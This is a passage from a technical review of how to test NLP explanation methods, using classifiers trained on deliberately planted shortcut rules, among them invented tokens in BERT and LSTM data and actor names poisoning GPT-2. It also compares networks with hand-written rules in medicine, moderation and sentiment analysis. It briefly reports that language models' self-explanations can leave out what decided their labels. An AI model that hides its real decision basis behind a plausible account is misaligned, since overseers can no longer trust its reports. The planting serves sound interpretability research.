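On ordinary data, nobody knows what a network relied on, so a mismatch between the explainer's word scores and the parser's rule trace could be due to either the network or the explainer. Researchers therefore plant a rule by altering the training data so that particular words decide the label. They then confirm that the trained network follows the rule and check whether the explainer ranks those words first.

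Human judgement can't replace the planted rule as a check on explainers. Sarpong and Commey describe ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the words that justified each label. Explainers that do well on other tests often miss those words. But a network may reach the same label through different words, so missing the marked words does not prove the explainer wrong.

### Three planted rules

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used three collections of English text: sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. A token is a word or a piece of one. The team invented tokens that no ordinary text contained, including #0 and #1, and planted one of three rules in each training set:

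- **Single token:** #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a rule, the researchers copied random texts, inserted the rule's tokens at random positions and set the label as the rule required. The copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two compound rules, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the rule's label.

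They then fine-tuned BERT and trained an LSTM on each set. These networks labelled at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while networks trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the planted rule was necessary for the high score. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the rule.

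### How often the explainers found the words

For the single-token rule, precision is the share of texts in which the planted token has the highest score. For the compound rules, it is the share of the rule's two tokens that are among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table averages the published figures over the three collections. The precision of random scores never exceeds 0.10.

| Method and setting | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
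|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME, replacing words, 100 copies | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
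| LIME, replacing words, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LIME, deleting words, 3,000 copies | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

With enough copies, LIME almost always finds a single planted token, but it finds only two-thirds to four-fifths of the tokens in a compound rule. An explanation method that passes the single-token test can therefore still fail on a two-part rule.

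The first two rows use the gradient of the output with respect to each word's vector, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that vector. The gradient is a list of numbers, which a researcher has to reduce to one score. Taking its length works almost perfectly on BERT. Taking the mean of its entries fails, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Researchers had dismissed the length as too crude because it cannot be negative. On the LSTM, the length identifies only about half the tokens of a compound rule, so a method that works well on one kind of network may not work as well on another.

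The other methods' settings matter too. On BERT, integrated gradients found the single token in 29% of the short film-review sentences when the baseline was a vector of zeros, and in 71% when it was BERT's mask token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved considerably between 100 and 1,000 copies, but hardly at all after that. On most of Müller and colleagues' news classifiers, LIME was already stable at 100 copies, so a stability check alone might not reveal that 100 is too few. All these figures come from a single run with one trained network per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

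### Where the missing words went

When LIME missed one of the two tokens in a compound rule, that token was often far down the list. On the full film reviews with the token-in-context rule, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.77 with 3,000 copies, but a reader would have had to go through 97 words on average to find both tokens. If LIME always put at least one of them in the top two, it put both there in 54% of reviews, and the missing token in the other 46% must have ranked about 208th on average. That is close to the bottom, since the results for random scores imply that a typical review had about 240 tokens.

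A token with a score near zero would usually rank around the middle, so the missing tokens probably had negative scores, as if they counted against the label they helped decide. The length of a gradient cannot be negative, which may be one reason this measure did better on BERT. When a word from the parser's rule trace is missing from the classifier's top three, it is worth checking the bottom of the list before concluding that the classifier ignored it.

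In many test texts, the planted rule and the review's sentiment led to the same label, so the review's own sentiment words could have lowered the planted tokens' ranking. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on texts where the planted rule reversed the original label, and the results were very similar.

Neither check shows that a network uses the third token in the token-in-context rule, because every planted test text for that rule contains it. A network that relied only on #0 and #1 would also label all those texts correctly. An explanation that ranked only #0 or #1 highly would then be right, but the test would count it as half wrong. Training discourages this simpler rule, because some ordinary texts contain a lone token that does not affect the label. BERT is unlikely to have learned it, since the gradient's length ranked both tokens at the top in nearly every text, and an ignored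 token would have almost no gradient. The case is less clear for the LSTM. Counting the labels it gives to texts with a lone #0 or #1 would show whether it uses the third token.

### Making the planted rule the only rule

A network may classify text accurately without using a planted feature if the original text already predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevented this by assigning the labels at random before planting anything. In 12,000 beer reviews, they changed every article to "the" if the random label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. Nothing else in a review could then predict its label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the articles.

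An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so anyone who took attention weights as an explanation would have concluded that the articles hardly mattered. One likely reason the weights were misleading is that an LSTM passes information along the text before the weights apply, so a word with a high weight may carry information from its neighbours.

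Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify using only those, did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review followed the label, some models also selected articles from the uninformative half. An explainer could make the same mistake with an EU sentence that names two agents, only one of which bears the duty.

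Zhou and colleagues also planted watermarks in photographs of birds. Explanation methods often identified a watermark as important when it was present, but did worse when the network had based its decision on the watermark's absence. The same difficulty arises when the parser rejects a text because it lacks an agent.

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) planted rules to test explanations that consist of the training texts that most influenced a prediction, instead of words. One rule labelled a text message as spam if it had fewer than 30 characters and contained a question mark. About a fifth of the matching messages were deliberately labelled as not spam. The network trained on this data followed the rule on 85% of test messages.

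For that rule, 88% of the supporting examples that AIDE retrieved were messages that followed it. With influence functions, the older method on which AIDE builds, 52% did, compared with 93% and 85% for two rules with a single condition, so the two-part rule was again the hardest for that method. A list of word scores could not fully express this rule, because a message's length is not a word. Retrieved examples could reveal it if someone notices that they are all short. The same approach could help test the suspicion that the EU classifier uses sentence length.

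### A planted cue traced through the network

Real cues rarely decide a label on their own, so Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker ones. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set, then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when the researchers inserted the name they had planted in negative reviews. Inserting the name planted in positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training set, the model mislabelled every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

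To find out how the name affected the label, the team used a form of interchange intervention. On positive reviews with the "bad" actor, they replaced the model's activations with those from the same reviews with a neutral name. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. An early layer added information to the name, and these heads copied it to the final position, where GPT-2 produces its answer.

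The team then inserted the "bad" actor's activations along this route while the network read a review with a neutral name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11 points, compared with 19.5 points for the actual name, so the route accounts for somewhat more than half of the effect. With the heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point.

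From this the team built an explainer called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads *h* that strongly favour one label and gives token *i* the score

HTA*ᵢ* = Σ*ₕ* *aₕᵢ* · *dₕᵢ*,

where *aₕᵢ* is the attention that the head pays to the token, and *dₕᵢ* is how far the information it would copy from there favours one label over the other.

The experiment compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each tested once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name. A good explainer should give the planted name clearly larger scores than the random one. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the average scores, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when nobody knows which names are planted. HTA also needs to run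 the network only once per text, while LIME ran it 3,000 times.

This comparison somewhat favours HTA, because the team designed it after studying how these networks handled this cue. The cue is also a single actor's name, similar to the single-token rule, on which LIME already does well. Eshuijs and colleagues point out a problem that would affect compound rules more. When a network combines information from several words, it may store the result at a later position, such as the full stop, and HTA would then give the full stop a high score. To apply the parser's rule to "Citizens must separate their recyclables", GPT-2 would have to identify "Citizens" as the subject of "separate", and it could store that fact at "separate" or any later token. HTA also can't explain the EU classifier as it stands, because the label comes from XGBoost rather than an attention head.

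### Asking a language model for its rule

Word scores do not show how the words combine, but when a generative language model does the classifying, a researcher can ask it for the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether the answers are correct. They gave models labelled strings of five words that followed rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains the word 'ox' and 'frog'". The models had to label new strings and, separately, state the rule. The new strings included awkward cases, such as misspelled keywords. A stated rule counted as correct if it matched the model's own labels on a wide range of strings, even if it was not the rule the researchers had in mind.

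The team scored each model on the three rules it handled best. GPT-3 labelled 90% of the awkward strings correctly and GPT-4 labelled 93%, but GPT-3's explanation of the rule was correct in only 7% of attempts, compared with 72% for GPT-4. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten kinds of rule with over 90% accuracy, but its explanations were wrong for all 200 rules. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, its explanations still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds.

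These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Even a model that scores 100% may not be reporting how it chose its own labels, because it could work out the rule from the labelled examples in the prompt, as any reader could. Sherburn and colleagues accept this and treat a correct statement of the rule as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

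*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a design that avoids the problem. The researchers fine-tuned language models to choose between options, such as two flats, according to randomly generated weights for their features. They estimated the weights each model used from its choices and compared them with the weights it reported. Because the models learned these weights in training, they could not infer them from examples in a prompt. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the original ones shows whether the reports merely reflect older preferences. The researchers conclude that language models can describe such decision processes. However, the weights describe features that contribute separately and are added together, whereas the parser's rule requires several conditions to hold at once.

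The experiment in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) is closer to the parser's case because its rules are logical. The researchers asked GPT-4 for its rule, applied that rule to the same objects, and checked whether it reproduced GPT-4's classifications. An office could do the same with sentences of law. It should not expect a perfect match, because even human participants in an earlier experiment with the same task usually described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them.

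Training might also improve a model's ability to explain itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than another model can. But a model's stated rule is weak evidence until an office has checked it against the model's labels. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such explanations sometimes systematically leave out what determined the decision.

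### What a missing match means for the parser

The parser's rule is more like the compound planted rules than the single-token rule, but it also depends on grammar. "The operators shall name the report" and "The report shall name the operators" contain the same words, but only the first has an agent as its subject. None of the three planted rules depends on grammar. Bastings and colleagues chose rules about words because explainers assign scores to words, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

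An explainer may therefore miss part of the parser's rule even if the network has learned all of it. Suppose LIME ranks all the rule's words at the top in 54% of sentences when a network follows the rule and in 5% when it follows some other rule. The 54% figure may be LIME's actual rate for the two-token rule on long reviews. If the network seems equally likely beforehand to follow the parser's rule or another one, a failed match on one sentence lowers the probability that it follows the parser's rule from 50% to about 33%. If the first rate were 99% instead of 54%, the same failure would lower the probability to about 1%. Over a large sample, the researcher should compare the match rate with 54%, not with 100%.

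The same ambiguity arises in other tests of explanations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a faithfulness score near zero can mean either that the explanations are wrong or that the test cannot detect correct ones. To tell these apart, the researchers delete the only sentiment word from a sentence, a change they know should matter, and check whether their test detects it.

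Before explaining the real classifier, Zhou and colleagues recommend trying the explainer on a classifier trained so that it must use known features. For the EU comparison, the planted rule should have the same form as the parser's rules. A researcher could choose a noun that is rare in EU law and label a sentence regulatory if that noun is the subject of a verb with "shall", but not if it is the object. Invented tokens would not work well because the frozen LEGAL-BERT has not learned useful vectors for them. The test set should include many sentences with the noun as object, because otherwise a classifier that only detects the noun would pass the behavioural check.

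That check might fail, because the EU classifier's averaged vector may not preserve who does what to whom. If XGBoost can't learn the planted relation from that vector, the researcher will have good reason, even without an explainer, to doubt that the real classifier follows the parser's rule.

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted rules are too simple. A network trained on real labels uses many overlapping cues, few of which decide the label alone. An explainer that always finds #0 may still miss a cue that only shifts the probability a little, so passing such a test is not enough reason to rely on it. But the objection is a much weaker defense of an explainer that fails. If LIME misses one of two words that fully determine a label, it is unlikely to do better with three words that depend on grammar and compete with other cues.

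A failure could still come from the artificial tokens rather than from how the explainer handles rules, because networks may process an invented token differently from a real word. Ordinary words avoid this problem, but explainers can fail on them too. In the beer reviews, the articles were the only thing that predicted the label, yet they received very little attention weight.

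## Comparisons with hand-written rules in medicine, moderation and sentiment analysis

Planted rules are artificial, but several research teams have compared neural classifiers with rules that people wrote for practical tasks. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the classifier relates to the rules. Some classifiers were trained on labels the rules produced, some were built separately from the rules, and others were trained to follow a rule.

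### Classifiers trained on the rules' own labels

The EU classifier learned from human labels, which may be why it disagrees with the parser. Training on silver labels rules out that explanation. *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases* (Nowak, Biesner and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of training on German chest X-ray reports from intensive-care patients at University Hospital Bonn. The researchers wrote a program that searched each report for particular terms, negations and expressions of doubt, and recorded which of six findings the report described. They then fine-tuned two versions of BERT on the program's labels for about 82,000 reports. One version had been pre-trained on public German text, including medical articles, and the other on the hospital's own reports.

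Medical research assistants also labelled 18,000 reports by hand, which took 197 hours. The team used 1,800 of these as a test set. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the version of BERT pretrained on the hospital's reports.

| Finding | Rules | BERT trained on the rules' labels | BERT trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 95.0 | 94.7 | 98.8 |
| Pulmonary congestion | 94.3 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
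| Pneumothorax | 87.8 | 87.0 | 96.0 |
| Infiltrates | 69.7 | 69.2 | 92.9 |
| Correctly placed catheter | 67.0 | 67.9 | 95.4 |
| Misplaced catheter | 36.9 | 38.1 | 91.7 |
| Average | 75.1 | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The other version of BERT averaged 75.0 after training on the rules' labels.

The rules and the network could get equal scores while making different mistakes. The test set has 151 reports of a misplaced catheter. Any system that found 60 of them and raised 114 false alarms would score 36.9, whichever 60 it found.

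Still, the network probably copied the rules' mistakes. BERT scored 91.7 on misplaced catheters when trained on human labels, so the silver labels must explain its score of 38.1. If the mistakes in those labels were random, they would partly cancel out over 82,000 reports and the network would do better than the rules. It did no better, which suggests that the mistakes followed patterns the network could learn. Counting the reports that both systems got wrong would test this directly, but the published tables compare each system only with the human labels. Even if the two systems' labels matched completely, the network might rely on different words from the rules.

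The network soon moved away from the rules when the team trained it further on human labels. With 500 human-labelled reports, about five and a half hours of work, its average score rose from 75.2 to 90.4 and its score for misplaced catheters rose from 38.1 to 73.6. With 2,000 or more reports, the earlier training on silver labels no longer gave a significant advantage.

Nowak and colleagues report that their results agree with earlier work on English X-ray reports, in which two networks, CheXbert and CheXpert++, learned from the labels of a rule-based labeller, CheXpert. In those studies too, networks trained only on the rules' labels performed about as well as the rules, and they outperformed the rules after further training on about 1,000 human-labelled reports or sentences.

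### When the classifier does better than the rules it learned from

A classifier trained only on silver labels from the rules can also outperform them. *Classifying the lifestyle status for Alzheimer's disease from clinical notes* (Shen, Schutte and colleagues, 2022) used hand-written rules to decide whether a sentence in a patient's notes described physical activity or inactivity. The rules matched keywords such as "active" and "inactivity", and reversed the label if a negation appeared in the five words before the keyword. The team trained several versions of BERT and three traditional models on 12,086 sentences labelled by the rules, and tested them on 200 sentences labelled by people.

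The rules correctly labeled 53% of the test sentences. The best version of BERT reached 93%, and a linear SVM using counts of words and short phrases reached 89%.

Most of the rules' errors were probably sentences they left unlabelled. The published precision and recall imply that the rules labelled about 45 test sentences as activity and 74 as inactivity, leaving about 80 unlabelled. (This assumes 122 activity and 78 inactivity sentences. The article's text gives these counts the other way round, which is inconsistent with its results table.) The labels the rules did give were right about 88% of the time.

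All 12,086 training sentences had one of the two labels, so BERT never learned to leave a sentence unlabelled. In the test it labelled every sentence, including those the rules could not handle. Much of its advantage therefore comes from always giving a label, and it may have departed from the rules less than the gap between 53% and 93% suggests.

This may also explain why the radiology network did no better than its rules. When the radiology program failed to recognise a finding, it recorded the finding as absent, and the network learned that mistake. The lifestyle rules seem to have added no label to the training data when they failed to find what they needed, so there was no mistake to learn. The EU parser works like the radiology program, since it labels a sentence non-regulatory whenever it finds no agent. A classifier trained on the parser's labels would probably learn to reject sentences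 about the ISSB too.

Shen and colleagues also compared individual errors. When BERT or the SVM labelled a sentence correctly and the rules did not, the relevant terms were in most cases outside the five-word window. BERT processes the whole sentence, so it had no such limit.

But using the whole sentence also caused errors. BERT mislabelled a patient who was "physically active without doing any aerobic exercise outside of cardiac rehab". The rules check only the words before "active", so "without" cannot reverse their label. BERT made a similar mistake when classifying patients' diets. One patient was told she "needn't worry" about calcium if she was "eating and drinking a normal diet". BERT labelled the diet abnormal, apparently because of "needn't". None of the five words before "normal" is a negation, so the rules as described would label the diet normal.

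BERT seems to have learned something like "a negation anywhere in the sentence reverses the label". This gives the same label as the rules when the negation falls inside the window. Only 515 of the 12,086 training sentences on physical activity had the inactivity label, so BERT had few examples to learn from about where a negation must appear. Silver labels remove human judgement as a source of disagreement, but do not ensure the network learns the rule that produced them.

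### Comparing the errors of systems built separately

Many organisations will instead compare their old rules with a classifier trained on human labels, as in the EU study. *Explainability in Hate Speech Detection*, a master's thesis at TU Wien (Reichel, 2022), describes such a comparison from a competition to detect offensive tweets. Reichel's team entered a fine-tuned BERT and a set of hand-written rules that matched patterns in a graph of each tweet's meaning. They then checked both approaches on 150 tweets from earlier years of the competition, using rules written separately for those years.

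| | BERT right | BERT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 113 | 13 |
| Rules wrong | 14 | 11 |

(The published counts add up to 151, so one tweet is counted twice or in error.)

These figures are close to those of the EU study. The rules were right on about 83% of the tweets and BERT on about 84%, and they disagreed on 18%. Both were wrong on about 7%, nearly three times the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Krippendorff's alpha between them comes to about 0.62, compared with 0.58 in the EU study. An alpha near 0.6 may therefore be fairly typical when hand-written rules and a neural classifier are each right about 80% to 85% of the time, but two studies are too few to establish this.

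In all 27 disagreements, BERT called the tweet offensive and the rules did not. BERT therefore flagged every tweet that the rules flagged, including their single false alarm. We would expect this if BERT had learned the patterns in the rules along with many others, but also if it reacted to offensive words in general, since the rules fire mostly on such words. On the competition's full test set, combining the two systems' positive labels gave the highest recall, so the rules must have caught some offensive tweets there that BERT missed.

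The EU systems, by contrast, disagree in both directions. A table of errors like the one above, split by direction, would be a quick way to describe how they relate before anyone runs an explainer.

### A language model and rules with a shared final step

In *Locally deployed large language model for real-world lecanemab eligibility pre-screening*, Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model than BERT to pre-screen patients for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. A patient qualifies only with a confirmed diagnosis, a positive test for amyloid protein, an MRI scan and a score of at least 22 on a memory test. Certain illnesses and medicines, such as anticoagulants, rule the treatment out.

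The team compared two systems for extracting this information from German memory-clinic reports. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025 and run on the hospital's own computers. The other was a program that used search patterns, small dictionaries of medicines and diseases, and rules for negation. Both passed what they extracted to the same hand-written classifier, which labelled each patient eligible, potentially eligible or not eligible.

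On 99 new reports, the pipeline with the language model agreed with two clinicians' joint decision in 94% of cases, and the one with extraction rules agreed in 80%. On the 97 reports the team had used to develop both systems, the figures were 96% and 90%. Agreement was therefore 10 percentage points lower on new reports for the extraction rules and 2 points lower for the language model, though with fewer than 100 reports in each set, chance could account for part of the drop. The EU parser's accuracy also fell on new sentences.

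Given their accuracies, the two pipelines must have assigned the same label to between 74% and 86% of patients. At least 14% of the labels differed, even though both pipelines used the same eligibility rules. Because the pipelines share a classifier, every difference must come from the extracted information. This makes differences easier to trace than in the EU study, where they could come from spaCy's grammatical tree, the dictionary or the conditions themselves.

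Miklitz and colleagues analysed the cases in which either pipeline's decision differed from the clinicians', so their study compares errors rather than explanations. But their system records much of the information needed to compare explanations. For each item, the language model had to give a value, a short summary of its reasoning and a word-for-word quotation from the report. The extraction rules produced similar records.

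Comparing these records could reveal differences that don't appear in the labels. Suppose the language model records a memory score of 20 and misses an anticoagulant, while the extraction rules find the anticoagulant and miss the score. Both pipelines would label the patient not eligible, but for different reasons. The recorded values would show those reasons exactly, because the final classifier uses nothing else. The quotations are less reliable evidence, because a language model can quote a passage that supports its answer without having relied on it.

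### Human rationales as a yardstick

The main part of Reichel's thesis compares labels and explanations, but it compares each system's explanations with people's. He used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Crowd workers had labelled each post, named the group it attacked and marked the words behind their decision (the rationale). Reichel's colleagues wrote one set of rules for posts attacking women and another for posts attacking gay people. The rules matched words and grammatical relations. Reichel took the matching words as the rules' explanation, so it is a rule trace in the sense used here.

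He compared the rules with three neural networks. He scored words by attention weight for BERT and a recurrent network (BiRNN), and with LIME for CNN-GRU, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. Each network's explanation was its five highest-scoring words. The table gives results for posts about women first, then for posts about gay people.

| System | F1 for labels | Token F1, all attacking posts | Token F1, correctly flagged posts |
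|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| BiRNN | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| CNN-GRU | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.33 |

Across all attacking posts, BERT's words matched the words people chose much better than the rules' words did. But the rules give no words for posts they don't flag, and they missed three-quarters of the attacks on women. When each system was judged only on the posts it flagged correctly, the two matched people's choices about equally well. Those were different sets of posts, since the rules correctly flagged only 36 attacks on women and BERT correctly flagged 92.

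Reichel trained BERT and the recurrent network on the crowd workers' rationales as well as their labels, which pushed the models' attention towards the words people had marked. CNN-GRU, which was trained without the rationales, scored lower. BERT's attention therefore matches human rationales partly because of that training, and the match is weak evidence of which words determined BERT's labels.

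On correctly flagged posts, the rules scored much higher than BERT on a second measure, intersection over union (0.49 and 0.64 against 0.23 and 0.18). This measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets, and counts a match if the result reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Much of the gap arises because BERT's list always had five words. If people marked two words and BERT's five include both, the result is 2/5, which fails at a threshold of 0.5. The rules usually returned one or two words, so they could reach the threshold on posts where people had marked few words.

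Reichel also tested faithfulness by removing words. If *m*(*x*) is the system's output for a post and *r* is the set of words in its explanation, then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*), and sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Among correctly flagged posts, the rules' comprehensiveness was 1.00 for those about women and 0.98 for those about gay people, compared with 0.75 and 0.87 for BERT. The rules were bound to have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that made a rule fire almost always stops it from firing. Their sufficiency was not perfect, because in about seven of the 36 posts about women, the matched words alone did not make any rule fire. Reichel had the program parse those words as a new text, and without the rest of the sentence it no longer found the required grammatical relation.

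### Why matching people is different from matching the rules

Reichel's scores do not show how well the rules' explanations match the networks'. Suppose people marked four words in a post, the rules returned two of them and a network returned the other two. Both would have a token F1 of 0.67 against the human rationale, although they share no words. If a network and a rule both relied on one word that nobody marked, they would agree completely but score zero against the human rationale. To compare the rules with a network, a researcher has to calculate the overlap between their explanations directly. Reichel's data would have allowed this for every post that both systems flagged.

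A classifier's reasons can even become more like people's when they depart from the rules. In "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties", an annotator would probably mark "It" as the actor, but the EU parser does not accept "It" as an actor. A classifier that relied on "It" would therefore share the annotator's reason while breaking the parser's rule.

Human rationales are also less consistent than they may appear. To estimate human performance, Reichel compared individual crowd workers' rationales with a combined rationale containing every word that any of them marked. The first two workers listed for each post had a token F1 of about 0.75 to 0.86, and the third worker's rationale was often missing. But the combined rationale includes each worker's own words, which raises the score. If two workers each marked three words and had none in common, both would still score 0.67 against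 the combined six. Reichel also found some labels and rationales hard to justify and concluded that they should not always count as the correct answer.

An office can compare a classifier's explanations with human rationales to find out whether the explanations will make sense to its staff. To test whether the classifier still follows the old policy, it needs to compare them with the rule trace instead. Human rationales and rule traces differ most in cases where people would have overruled the policy.

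### Training a network to follow a rule

Some researchers try to build a rule into a network during training. In sentiment analysis, a popular rule is that the clause after "but" decides the sentiment of a sentence. "The casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" is negative because of its second clause. Developers had usually judged these methods by accuracy. But as Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) point out in *PERCY*, a network could label this sentence correctly without following the rule, because of the word "bad" in the first clause.

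Their PERCY score checks which clause influenced the prediction. An explainer first gives each word a score, positive if the word supports a positive label and negative otherwise. If *P* is the network's probability for a positive label, the contribution of a clause *C* is

*E*(*C*) = *P* · (sum of the positive scores in *C*) + (1 − *P*) · (sum of the sizes of the negative scores in *C*).

The PERCY score is the share of sentences for which the network predicts the correct label, the clause named by the rule contributes more than the other clause, and the difference is statistically significant. That clause is the second one for "but" and "yet", and the first for "though" and "while".

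Gupta and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on film reviews and tweets. Each classifier combined a convolutional network (CNN) or an LSTM with one of five kinds of word vector. Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector in every sentence, while ELMo and BERT adjust it to the context. SentiBERT adds a mechanism to BERT meant to combine the sentiment of phrases according to the grammar of the sentence.

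Half of the classifiers were also trained with rule distillation, which adjusts the network's predictions towards what the rule requires and then trains the network on a mixture of these adjusted predictions and the human labels. The table shows results for the CNN on 1,078 film-review sentences, explained with LIME. The fourth column is the PERCY score divided by accuracy, which gives the share of correctly labelled sentences that pass.

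| Word vectors | Accuracy | PERCY score | Passes among correct labels | PERCY score with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 75% | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| ELMo | 82% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| BERT | 83% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 98% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| SentiBERT | 88% | 9% | 10% | 8% |

The best classifier, ELMo with distillation, passed the test on 25% of the sentences. SentiBERT had one of the lowest scores despite its design. Fine-tuning BERT raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points but barely changed its PERCY score. Across the 40 classifiers, the rankings by accuracy and by PERCY score were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of at most 0.15.

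Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that rule distillation makes almost no difference holds for the CNNs in the table, but not for every network they tested. For an LSTM with GloVe vectors on tweets, distillation raised the score from 6% to 12% with LIME, from 5% to 16% with SHAP and from 6% to 22% with integrated gradients. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 72.2%. Distillation may therefore have changed what this network relied on, which could not be seen from accuracy alone.

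### How strict the PERCY score is

The paper takes a score below 25% to mean that the networks based fewer than a quarter of their decisions on the right clause. This is doubtful because a network that follows the rule perfectly can still fail the significance requirement. Suppose a network ignores the first clause and decides only on "horrible". If "horrible" scores 1 and every other word scores 0, the average score in a second clause of *n* words is 1/*n*, and the standard error of that average is also 1/*n*. Welch's *t*-test, a common way to compare two averages, then gives *t* = 1, which is never significant.

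The same requirement also makes the test hard to pass by luck. If a network drew on both clauses equally, random variation would produce a significant difference in the right direction in only about 2.5% of sentences. Most published scores are well above that. PERCY scores are therefore more useful for ranking classifiers than for estimating how often each one follows the rule. To get the missing reference point, researchers could plant the rule by training a network on data in which only the clause after "but" predicts the label, then measure its score.

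The rule also does not suit every sentence in the test. Gupta and colleagues selected sentences by their structure, but the rule assumes that the clauses express opposite sentiments. They quote a review that calls a film "gorgeously strange" and "deeply concerned with morality", then adds after "but" that it refuses to spell things out. The human label is positive, and the praise comes before "but". A classifier that relies on the first clause here gives the right label for a sensible reason, yet it fails the test on this sentence. As in the EU study, training on human labels can therefore lead a network to depart from the rule.

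The PERCY score does add up word scores over whole clauses, which is worth copying. Neely and colleagues found that explainers often disagree about individual words. But when Gupta and colleagues ranked the 40 classifiers by PERCY score, the rankings from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all correlated with one another, with a Kendall's tau above 0.5. Adding up scores probably helps explainers agree, although the two results are not directly comparable because rankings of classifiers are easier to reproduce than rankings of words.

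The same approach would suit the EU classifier. A researcher could add up LIME's scores for the words of the subject, such as "The relevant Member State", and compare the total with that for the verb and its auxiliary. A classifier that followed the parser's rule should give the subject substantial weight. The researcher would need to compare subjects of similar length, because a longer phrase has more scores to add.

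## Extracting rules from the trained classifier and comparing them with the originals

The PERCY score tests for a single rule that researchers chose in advance. In rule extraction, a program instead searches for the readable rules that best reproduce the classifier's labels. These rules are conditions, like the parser's own rules, so a researcher can compare the two sets directly.

The researcher first decides which features the rules may use, such as words or grammatical links. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of the classifier's labels that the rules reproduce, preferably on new texts.

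The EU parser is already a rule set of this kind, although nobody fitted it to the classifier. It gives the same label as the classifier on about 80% of the test sentences, so its fidelity is about 0.80. Extracted rules describe the classifier better than the old rules only if their fidelity is higher than this.

### From decision trees to rules about words

Rule extraction is older than modern language models. In 1995 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree from a trained network's answers. Where too few training examples reach a branch of the tree, TREPAN makes up new ones and has the network label them. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls such programs "pedagogical" because they use only a network's inputs and outputs. "Decompositional" methods use the network's weights and internal values instead, and most can handle only very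 small networks.

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extracted rules from a network that sorted online newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. For each post, they calculated whether each word counted for or against the class the network had predicted. They then gave the results for the 1,000 most informative words to RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules for one class at a time.

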